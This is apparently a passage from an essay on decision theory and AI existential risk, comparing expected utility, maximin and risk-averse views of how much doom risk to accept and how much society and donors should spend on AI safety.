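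Maximin's implications are worse if the improvement costs money. Suppose everyone could lower the chance of doom from 99% to 3% by giving up a day's wages. In the worst case, they would lose the wages and die anyway. Maximin therefore implies that they should keep the money, if the enjoyment they would get from it before doom counts at all.

Log utility with an infinite prize also can't distinguish the two gambles, because a 1% chance of infinite utility and a 97% chance both have infinite expected utility, so the table lists the value of the fall as undefined. Both views could avoid this problem by adding a rule that, between gambles with the same possible outcomes, the one more likely to turn out well is better. But a supporter of maximin would then be using probabilities, and would have to explain why they matter when comparing two gambles but not when comparing a gamble with the status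 quo.

A better defence is that Rawls never intended maximin for choices like this one, where the probabilities are given. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how to limit worst-case reasoning to what people don't know. It applies such reasoning to the productivity of safety research, but still uses the probability of catastrophe at each level of productivity. By this reasoning, a fall from 99% to 3% would be an enormous improvement.

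This defence works for the 99% and 3% gambles, but it doesn't fully justify maximin as a guide to AI safety. People often know that one option is safer than another without knowing how safe either is. For example, engineers might be confident that extra safeguards make a system less likely to escape human control, but have no idea whether they lower the risk from 99% to 90% or from 3% to 2%. If doom were still possible with the safeguards, maximin would give the engineers no reason to install them.

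## How much is a small reduction in risk worth?

A research programme or a new law might lower the chance of doom by one percentage point, and a single donor would lower it by far less. If somebody is going to build AI anyway, then under expected utility a one-point reduction is worth the same at any level of risk. Someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight values that reduction much more when the risk is already low.

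How much people would pay for a small reduction in risk depends partly on what else they could do with the money, which may be very little if they expect to die. Individual donors can also reach opposite conclusions about funding AI safety, depending on whether they most want to avoid bad outcomes or wasted money.

### One percentage point

If *q* is the chance of flourishing, building AI has an expected utility of *qF*. Lowering the chance of doom by one percentage point therefore adds 0.01*F*, whether *q* starts at 1% (the 99% gamble) or 97% (the 3% gamble). Diminishing value can change *F*, but each percentage point is still worth the same.

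Cutting the risk of doom from 99% to 98% turns one of 100 equally likely futures from doom into flourishing, and so does cutting it from 3% to 2%. The two cuts may not feel equal, because the first doubles the chance of survival while the second removes a third of the danger.

For someone who squares the chance of flourishing, a reduction in risk that raises that chance from 1% to 2% is worth 0.02² − 0.01², or 0.0003 of the value of flourishing. A reduction that raises it from 97% to 98% is worth 0.98² − 0.97², or 0.0195, which is 65 times as much.

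| View | Value of going from 99% to 98% | Value of going from 3% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.01*F* | 0.01*F* |
| Ben (exponent 1.32) | 0.0034*F* | 0.0131*F* |
| Chances squared | 0.0003*F* | 0.0195*F* |
| Chances cubed | 0.000007*F* | 0.0285*F* |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 |

On Bostrom's figures, cutting the risk by one percentage point is always worth 14 years of life per person under expected value. Someone who squares the chance of survival values the same cut at five months when the risk is 99% and at 27 years when the risk is 3%. Compared with expected value, they value the cut less when the risk is above about 50%, and up to twice as much when it is lower. Under maximin, a cut has value only if it brings the risk to zero, and it is then worth the whole of *F*, however small the remaining risk was.

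Safety work may remove a proportion of the risk instead of a fixed number of percentage points. Gan models a lab that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, so that customers receive 11.5% less in AI services than they otherwise would while the technology is advancing. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Under expected utility, the programme is worth more than twice as much in the first case, because it removes 24 points instead of 11. For someone who squares the chances, it is worth about 0.18*F* in both cases, because the larger cut at high risk almost exactly offsets the lower value of each point.

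This assumes that the gamble will go ahead. If people can refuse it, the first percentage point of risk reduction is worth nothing on Bostrom's figures, because it raises the gamble's value from 14 years to 28, which is still less than the 40 people have without it. The second point raises the value to 42 years and so is worth two years, and every later point is worth the full 14. Judging a long research programme one point at a time would therefore be a mistake, because the first point has no value alone but is needed to reach the later ones.

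Few people can be sure that everyone would refuse to build AI, though. If there is a 50% chance that others will build it regardless, even cutting the risk from 99% to 98% has half its usual value.

### Money is cheap to the doomed

Suppose two people can each pay to cut their risk of doom by one percentage point. One faces a 99% risk and the other 3%, and both would pay out of what they will have if they survive. The first person will probably never need the money, so giving it up costs them almost nothing in expectation. Economists call this the *dead-anyway effect*.

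Suppose a survivor with wealth *w* has utility *U*(*w*), and an extra dollar is worth *U*′(*w*) to them. If money is worthless after doom, giving up a dollar costs *qU*′ in expected utility, while a small increase Δ in the chance of survival gains Δ*U*. The most they would pay is therefore about

$$\frac{\Delta}{q}\times\frac{U(w)}{U'(w)}.$$

Willingness to pay for a small reduction in risk is proportional to 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of avoiding the catastrophe, so it is about 97 times as high at a 99% risk as at a 3% risk. For someone who squares *q*, the gain from the reduction becomes 2*q*Δ*U* and the cost of spending a dollar becomes *q*²*U*′. They would pay in proportion to 2/*q*, which is twice as much at every level of risk.

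These formulas hold only for small changes, but a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the chance of survival. The table therefore gives exact figures for someone with a γ of 2 whose life would continue at today's standard of living if they survived. As in Jones's work, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.

| View | Share of later consumption paid for 99% to 98% | Share paid for 3% to 2% |
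|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 75% | 5.8% |
| Chances squared | 82% | 10.9% |

Both people pay more for the cut when the risk is 99% than when it is low, because money they can use only if they survive is worth less to them at 99%. For the person who maximises expected utility, the benefit of the cut is the same at both risk levels. For the person who squares the chances, the benefit is 65 times smaller at 99%, but the value of the money is about 9,400 times smaller.

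A high willingness to pay is therefore a poor guide to where safety money does the most good. Suppose a government can cut the risk by one percentage point on either of two equally populated islands, one facing a 99% chance of destruction and the other a 3% chance. The people on the first island would pay far more for the reduction, but the expected number of lives saved is the same on either island.

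The dead-anyway effect also depends on when people pay. Money spent on safety today could have bought food or holidays that people would enjoy before any disaster. If half the cost falls before doom, someone who maximises expected utility would pay only about twice as much for a one-point reduction when the risk is 99% as when it is 3%, instead of 97 times as much. Someone who squares the chances would pay more at 3% than at 99% once about 1% of the cost falls before doom. Since safety research has to come before the danger it prevents, the dead-anyway effect probably has little bearing on how much to spend on it.

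### What should a society spend?

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. Americans cut economic activity by about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years if the money removed the whole risk.

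Jones's model assumes a 1% chance of doom, which would come in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With a risk-aversion coefficient (γ) of 2 and no concern for future generations, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

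These figures seem much too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. In his March 2025 draft, Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the effect on risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

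The table shows the results when the model counts the losses from all ten years. It also covers higher risks and a planner who squares the probabilities.

| Chance of doom | Share of GDP, by Jones's method | Charging for all ten years | The same, with chances squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 27% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% | 23% |
| 99% | 60% | 39% | 39% |

With the full cost included, a 1% risk no longer justifies any spending, and optimal spending would be zero in most of the simulations. Jones's broader claim, that people should spend at least 1% of GDP for their own sake, then holds only if the risk within the decade is at least about 2.6%. Many forecasters would give a higher figure, though often over a longer period.

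The planner spends more when the risk is 99%, even though the model has no dead-anyway effect, because each dollar removes a proportion of the risk, and the same proportion of a larger risk is more percentage points. If a dollar always removed the same number of percentage points, a planner who maximises expected utility would spend the same whether the risk was high or low.

Squaring the chance of survival almost quadruples spending when the risk is 3% but hardly changes it when the risk is 99%. At 99%, a planner who does this would not spend the first dollar, because it makes survival only slightly more likely. They would still fund a programme big enough to bring the risk down to about 53%, since each percentage point of risk removed is worth more than the one before. A cautious government facing a very high risk could therefore be right to reject a small safety budget and accept an enormous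 one.

Concern for future people raises the amount worth spending. Jones considers counting one future generation as large as the present one, and values each of its members' lives at twice the remaining life of an average person today. With the full cost included, a 1% risk would justify spending about 5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, recommend that governments rely on ordinary cost–benefit analysis instead. They argue that it already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The longtermist argument, they say, would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and no democratic government could adopt such a policy.

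### Giving up most of a fortune

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate what share of consumption people would permanently give up to make AI safe. They assume log utility, a 3% discount rate and economic growth of 30% a year if AI succeeds. People would give up about 87% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and about 25% to remove two 1% risks, one immediate and the other 50 years later.

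The payments are less extreme than they sound because people would soon be far richer. At 30% growth, giving up 87% of consumption sets them back about seven years, and giving up 25% sets them back one year. People would still have to live on an eighth of today's consumption at first, which many could not survive.

Growiec and Prettner also find that with a γ of 1.5, a planner should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction, which rules out even the 3% gamble. That is far below the figures from Jones's model, mainly because their results imply a much higher value of life, and less because of curvature. They imply that life stops being worth living only when consumption falls to about 1/47,000 of today's level. With a γ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption,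 their other assumptions would give a break-even risk of about 16%.

Willingness to pay under log utility is less sensitive to this choice. With a year of life worth six times a year's consumption, people would still give up about 80% of their consumption to remove the 10% risk. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world invests far too little in AI safety is better supported than their 0.28% limit on acceptable risk. But their calculation assumes that the payment makes AI completely safe, so it estimates what eliminating the risk would be worth, not how much researchers could usefully spend.

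### Safety as a luxury

The diminishing value of extra consumption does not change how a one-point reduction in risk at 99% compares with one at 3%, but it does affect how much of their income people would give up for either. That share rises as people get richer. If consumption grew tenfold, the value of a year of life would rise from six times a year's consumption to 69 times with a γ of 2, but only to 8.3 times with log utility.

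*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) builds a model around this effect. New technology makes people richer and also more dangerous to themselves, and a planner decides each year how much consumption to sacrifice for safety. At first the planner sacrifices nothing and the yearly risk of catastrophe rises. Later the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the risk falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise the planner never gives up enough consumption, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

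In one example, γ is 1.5 and the current risk is 0.1% a year. The planner spends nothing on safety for about another 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. The delay in spending fits the corrected version of Jones's model, in which a 1% risk over a decade is too small to justify any spending.

Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would spend less time in the dangerous period. A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), finds that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually positive and may be high. This is an argument against slowing technology in general when existing technology is already dangerous, but a much weaker one against delaying the AI gamble. If the danger comes from the act of building AI, building it sooner doesn't make it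 safer, but a delay that leaves time for safety research might.

Better knowledge can also reduce the amount of AI services that customers give up for safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, customers lose 13% of these services. The loss falls to 4.1% if the regulator knows that safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes and doesn't have to allow for lower productivity. Studying how productive safety research is could therefore be valuable even if it did not reduce the risk directly.

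### Bad worlds and wasted efforts

Suppose a researcher could lower the chance of doom by one in a million over a career. With 8.3 billion people alive, that would save 8,300 lives in expectation. But the researcher's work will almost certainly make no difference to whether doom happens, and a cautious person might react to that in two ways.

Someone who is cautious about the state of the world cares about the overall risk of doom, which the researcher lowers slightly. If they square the chance of flourishing, they value the researcher's career as if it saved about 16,000 lives when the risk is 3%, and about 170 when it is 99%. People can also be cautious about their own effect. This is called *difference-making risk aversion*, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that one's efforts achieve nothing or do harm. Someone who squares the researcher's one-in-a-million chance of personally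 preventing doom gets one in a trillion, and values the career at less than a hundredth of a life.

Two people with the same risk function and the same estimates can differ by a factor of about two million in how much they value a small reduction in risk when the risk is 3%. One would be more willing than an expected-value maximiser to work on AI safety, if doom is close to the worst outcome, which Pettigrew's argument gives reason to doubt. The other would choose almost any other option over working on AI safety.

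The disagreement is sharper when a project could also cause harm. Suppose a project has a two-in-a-million chance of preventing doom and a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. It lowers the overall risk by one in a million, so someone who wants to avoid bad worlds supports it. Someone who squares the chances of making a difference gives almost no weight to the possible success and double weight to the possible disaster, so they think the project is worse than doing nothing.

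*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by the effective altruism research group Rethink Priorities, applies both kinds of caution to real and hypothetical charities. It compares two projects to reduce existential risk with work on global health and animal welfare. One project has a higher expected value than the other but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

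The results depend heavily on how long the benefits of preventing a catastrophe would last. If they last 10,000 to 100,000 years, both expected value and aversion to bad worlds favour the existential-risk projects, which are between 5 and 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best option. If the benefits last only 100 to 1,000 years, these projects are about as good as campaigns to free hens from cages. (Those campaigns prevent more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, according to the group's estimates of how much hens can suffer.)

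Even slight difference-making risk aversion makes the higher-risk project worse than doing nothing. The safer project is still worthwhile under slight aversion, but not under moderate aversion. Rethink Priorities illustrates the limit with a choice between saving ten people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. Expected value favours the gamble if the chance is above 1%. For anyone who would require at least a 3% chance before taking the gamble, none of the existential-risk projects is worth funding.

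A power risk function with an exponent of about 1.31 would produce that 3% threshold. Ben's exponent is slightly higher, so he would fund none of them if he applied his caution to his own impact. He might put them first if he applied it to the state of the world instead. For an individual donor, the choice of what to apply caution to can therefore matter much more than the degree of caution.

### Is it benevolent to want to make a difference?

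In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), Buchak argues that caution about risk or unknown odds can be a good reason to divide donations among several charities instead of giving everything to the most promising one. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding, and a donation would save ten lives if given to one that succeeds. Either giving everything to one charity or giving half to each would save five lives in expectation. Someone who squares the chance of saving at least a given number of lives values giving to one charity at 2.5 lives and splitting at about 3.1, because splitting makes it less likely that they save nobody.

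Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas argue in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024) that this kind of caution can conflict with benevolence, understood as wanting the world to be better. A difference-maker can prefer an action that makes the world worse by any reasonable standard.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike from the north or the south. A dam will fail in a northern storm and drown 110 people, but will hold in a southern one. An engineer can strengthen the dam so that a northern storm drowns only 100. Or she can rebuild it so that it survives a northern storm but fails in a southern one, drowning 99. Rebuilding is clearly better, since it leaves a 50% chance of 99 deaths rather than 100. But compared with doing nothing, strengthening the dam can only save lives, while rebuilding it either saves 110 people or kills 99. An engineer who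 is averse to doing harm would therefore strengthen it.

Some people would defend her, perhaps by saying that she would be responsible for the 99 deaths in a way that she is not responsible for deaths she merely fails to prevent. That is a moral reason to treat causing harm differently from failing to prevent it, but it doesn't support a donor who avoids AI safety just because the donation will probably achieve nothing.

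Greaves and her co-authors also argue that difference-making risk aversion is self-defeating for groups. Suppose a million donors can each save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. A donor who squares the probability of success values the gamble at 0.02 lives and chooses the certain option. If every donor does this, they save a million lives in total, when they would almost certainly have saved about two million if they had all gambled.

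AI is less straightforward because doom happens either to everyone or to no one. Suppose the same million donors could together lower its probability by one percentage point. That is worth 83 million lives in expectation, but there would still be a 99% chance their money made no difference. If the group squared that 1% chance, it would value the cut at 830,000 lives and choose to save a million people for certain instead. Pooling money makes success likely when donors fund many independent projects, but here it increases their combined effect while leaving success unlikely.

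A donor can avoid much of the problem by counting a reduction in the probability of doom as a difference made, whether or not doom would otherwise have happened. Rethink Priorities also tests this approach, giving extra weight to pessimistic estimates of how much a project changes the risk. The higher-risk project then does much worse than it does under expected value, and for donors who strongly dislike unknown odds, it is worse than doing nothing. The safer project can still be a good choice because it is likely to lower the risk and unlikely to raise it.

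## Whose attitude to risk should count?

Donors can each act on their own attitude to risk, because one person's gift doesn't stop anyone else from giving differently. Building transformative AI is a single decision that binds everyone. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery, but a patient can refuse an operation, while no individual can opt out of the risk from an AI launch. A ban binds everyone too, including people who will soon die of diseases that AI might have cured.

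Any limit on acceptable risk will therefore be too high for some people and too low for others. There is a good argument for leaning towards caution when choosing for people alive today, though it still allows the 3% gamble if the benefits of AI are large enough. That argument is much harder to extend to future generations.

### Who has most to gain?

Jones points out that people with different incomes, or different values of γ, will feel very differently about the same gamble. His utility function gives an idea of how differently. Suppose AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years of life, and that each person's consumption would otherwise stay the same. The break-even risk then depends heavily on how much a person consumes now. (The average American consumes about $40,000 a year.)

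| Yearly consumption | Break-even risk, γ = 2 | Break-even risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 29% | 31% |
| $40,000 | 14% | 8% |
| $80,000 | 7% | 2% |
| $200,000 | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Someone who consumes $20,000 a year would take the 3% gamble at either curvature, and someone who consumes $200,000 would refuse it at both. But with a γ of 2, the figures also imply that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is absurd, because a large part of humanity lives on less than that and plainly wants to go on living. Jones fitted his function to Americans, so we can't use it to estimate how much risk the world's poorest people would accept. More plausibly, poorer people would accept more risk than richer ones, provided they share in the new wealth.

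Age has more effect on when people should want AI to be launched than on whether they should want it at all. The next table applies Bostrom's launch-time formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming the chance of doom starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Years left without AI | Launch at or below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | none |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
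| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

The formula assumes that a person's chance of dying is the same every year. Young people are unlikely to die in the next decade or two, so their best wait is longer than the figure in the table.

Serious illness has the same effect as old age, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should want an earlier launch. He doesn't claim that they do. A grandmother may prefer a delay for her grandchild's sake, and people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

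The decision-makers may not be typical either. Bostrom worries that if they are never very old or very sick, each new group of them could find its own reasons to wait, and the launch might never happen. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single actor or an international body controlled the timing.

### Priority for the worse off

Bostrom argues that these differences strengthen the case for speed if policy follows *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. The worse off have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds. Bostrom also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left, on average, than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average, so their youth doesn't favour delay.

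The best launch date depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with few years left, old people's interests get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond that age is not much better than reaching it. The best launch date is then significantly later, because the young have the most to lose and the old have little to gain.

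Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but weak evidence about the value of another thousand years.

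Bostrom also ranks people by how they would fare without AI. A prioritarian could instead give priority to the people whose lives actually turn out worst. If the gamble ended in doom, these people would include all the children it killed, so this version of prioritarianism favours more caution.

### Choosing for other people

Suppose a friend is in pain and you don't know whether they have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave them with moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should use ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or you know your friend would take the chance.

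Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, examines the principle that Buchak draws from such cases. Under this principle, when you choose for another person, you should follow their attitude to risk if you know it. If you don't, you should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, so that they can't reasonably complain that you gambled with their welfare.

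Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of a gamble's outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. Someone that cautious would value an even chance of $100 at about $17. With a power risk function, their exponent would be about 2.6, which gives a break-even risk of 75% on Bostrom's figures. The break-even risk would be 24% if flourishing were twice as good as the status quo, and 2.8% if AI brought only infinite wealth and γ were 2. So even this much caution rules out the 3% gamble only when the benefits of AI are fairly small.

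Nobody knows how future people will feel about risk, so Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. Pettigrew relies on a similar idea when he argues that cautious donors might have reason to hasten extinction. Mogensen replies that the reasons for respecting people's attitudes don't apply to people who may never exist.

He starts with two people who both weight a possible gain by the square of its probability. They can each have a welfare of 5, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss raises their total welfare from 10 to 11 however it lands, so somebody who cared only about the total would choose it. But each person values the toss at only 2.75, a quarter of 11, so both would refuse it. Respecting their attitudes therefore means first working out how each person values their own prospects, then adding up those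 values.

That method fails for someone who will exist only if humanity survives. Mogensen argues that people who never exist have no level of welfare, not even zero, so there is no way to calculate what the gamble is worth to them. Some philosophers disagree and do assign them zero. Mogensen also finds a problem with considering each possible population separately and asking how its members would value their prospects if they existed. In one gamble with three equally likely outcomes, adding one person with a life worth living to one of the outcomes lowers the gamble's value from 6.7 to 4.6, though nobody is worse off. The addition gives two of the outcomes the same population, so the method evaluates them together and discounts them for the risk each member faces.

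The principle still applies to people alive today, since they exist whatever anyone decides. Mogensen accepts that restriction, but thinks it makes the principle largely irrelevant to the distant future. The principle remains relevant to AI, because the gamble would put more than eight billion existing people at risk.

### The Faust parameter

People can also skip the theory and name the largest risk they would accept. In his 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. By the break-even formula, he would have to think the answers would make the future about 2% better.

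Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the 2% was the risk he would tolerate, not an estimate of the danger, as some readers had thought. He separately estimated a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

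He has since become far more worried. In a 2025 post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he urged governments to be more careful, and in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation. Both posts are about how dangerous AI is, and he could have changed his mind about that without changing how much danger he would accept.

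Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new AI model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for every rival company's releases. Humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving ten such releases and only a 49% chance of surviving 35. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases to 2% would require limiting the risk of each to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

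This arithmetic assumes that each release brings a new, independent danger. If the 2% instead reflects doubt about whether a whole family of models is safe, surviving the first release is some evidence that the second is safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. But newer models are usually more capable, so the safety of one model is limited evidence that the next is safe.

The acceptable level of risk from AI development has to be a total that all developers share. Otherwise, the most reckless developer sets the level of risk for everybody. Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of doom of about 10–25% and have carried on building AI. This doesn't prove they consider such odds acceptable, since they may expect their rivals to build it anyway.

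### Can humanity consent?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family. You would refuse. The driver at least asks you first, whereas AI companies have not asked the billions of people whose lives they may be risking.

He finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in 1945. Beforehand, physicists on the Manhattan Project could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the possibility and found it very unlikely, though their report called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and almost nobody outside the project knew about the risk.

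In medicine, informed consent gives each patient the right to refuse, but Häggström explains why this right is hard to extend to a project that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, no such project could go ahead, and much of the technology that has made people richer would never have arrived. Requiring only a majority would expose the minority to a risk they hadn't consented to. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, cars or the internet. Those are weak precedents for AI because none of them threatened to kill everyone.

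Häggström would settle for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thinks neither condition holds now. Even an election that met both would probably reflect the median voter's attitude to risk, and that voter might accept more risk than Buchak's principle allows. Voters in one country would also be choosing for the rest of the world.

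### Is it worse if everyone dies together?

For Jones's planner, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. The two are also equally bad in Bostrom's simplest model, and he says in a footnote that the chance of doom could stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies.

One reader of his paper objected that if a 97% chance of extinction is worth accepting for the sake of 1,400-year lives, then so is killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% such lives. Most people would find that plan monstrous. The reader argued that the chance of extinction is even worse, because under the plan the survivors could have descendants.

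Bostrom replied that killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected consequences are identical. He added that the plan would leave people with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would object to even if everyone had started with the same chance. These are good reasons to dislike the plan, but they don't answer the point about descendants.

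Economists call a preference for separate deaths over a single disaster with the same expected death toll *catastrophe aversion*. Diminishing value can explain it. Suppose the value of a population is the square root of its size, with today's population counting as 1. Losing 10% of people for certain leaves a value of 0.95, while a 10% chance of losing everyone leaves an expected value of 0.9. A concern for equality has the opposite effect, because if everyone lives or dies together, nobody is worse off than anyone else.

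Giving bad outcomes extra weight can also make extinction worse, depending on whether the weight applies to the total number of survivors or to each person's chance of survival. A planner who squares the chances and looks at the total number of survivors values a 10% chance of extinction as if only 81% of people survived, which is worse than losing 10% for certain. But if the planner first asks how each person values their own chance of survival, as Mogensen thinks respect for their attitudes requires, the two cases are equally bad. People's caution about their own deaths therefore can't explain why extinction would be worse, so the explanation has to be something else they care about, such as their families or the future of humanity.

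Treating extinction as worse than the sum of individual deaths matters most when AI has little to offer. Suppose this extra harm gives doom a value of −*S* instead of zero, where *S* is the value of the status quo. On Bostrom's figures, the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 94%. If AI brings infinite wealth but no other benefit, and γ is 2, the break-even risk falls by nearly half, from 7.1% to 3.7%.

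### How much risk would the public accept?

One reader told Häggström that they would accept a 1% risk of extinction for the benefits of superintelligence and would seriously consider 20%. Häggström replied that ordinary people would reject such reasoning and should at least have a say "before we set the world on fire". The evidence that they would reject it was anecdotal.

Recent surveys offer some evidence about how dangerous Americans think AI is. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 people online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to its summary, two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. "Likely" meant a chance of at least 61%.

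*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. 27% of them said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all those surveyed named AI as one of their top two issues. The title overstates these results, because voters who care about the risk may still leave AI out of their top two if they have more immediate worries or doubt that politicians can do anything about it.

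These answers don't measure how much risk people would accept. Two people could be equally unwilling to run even a 1% risk of extinction, though one thinks extinction is likely and the other thinks it very unlikely.

Axios points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But people refuse to board a dangerous plane partly because they can take a safer one, and a patient with a fatal illness might accept a drug that is far riskier than that. A useful survey would have to specify what AI offers, what will happen without it, and whether waiting would make it safer. It should also have separate questions about a person's own death and everyone's, since someone who would risk their own life to live another thousand years might not risk their children's lives.
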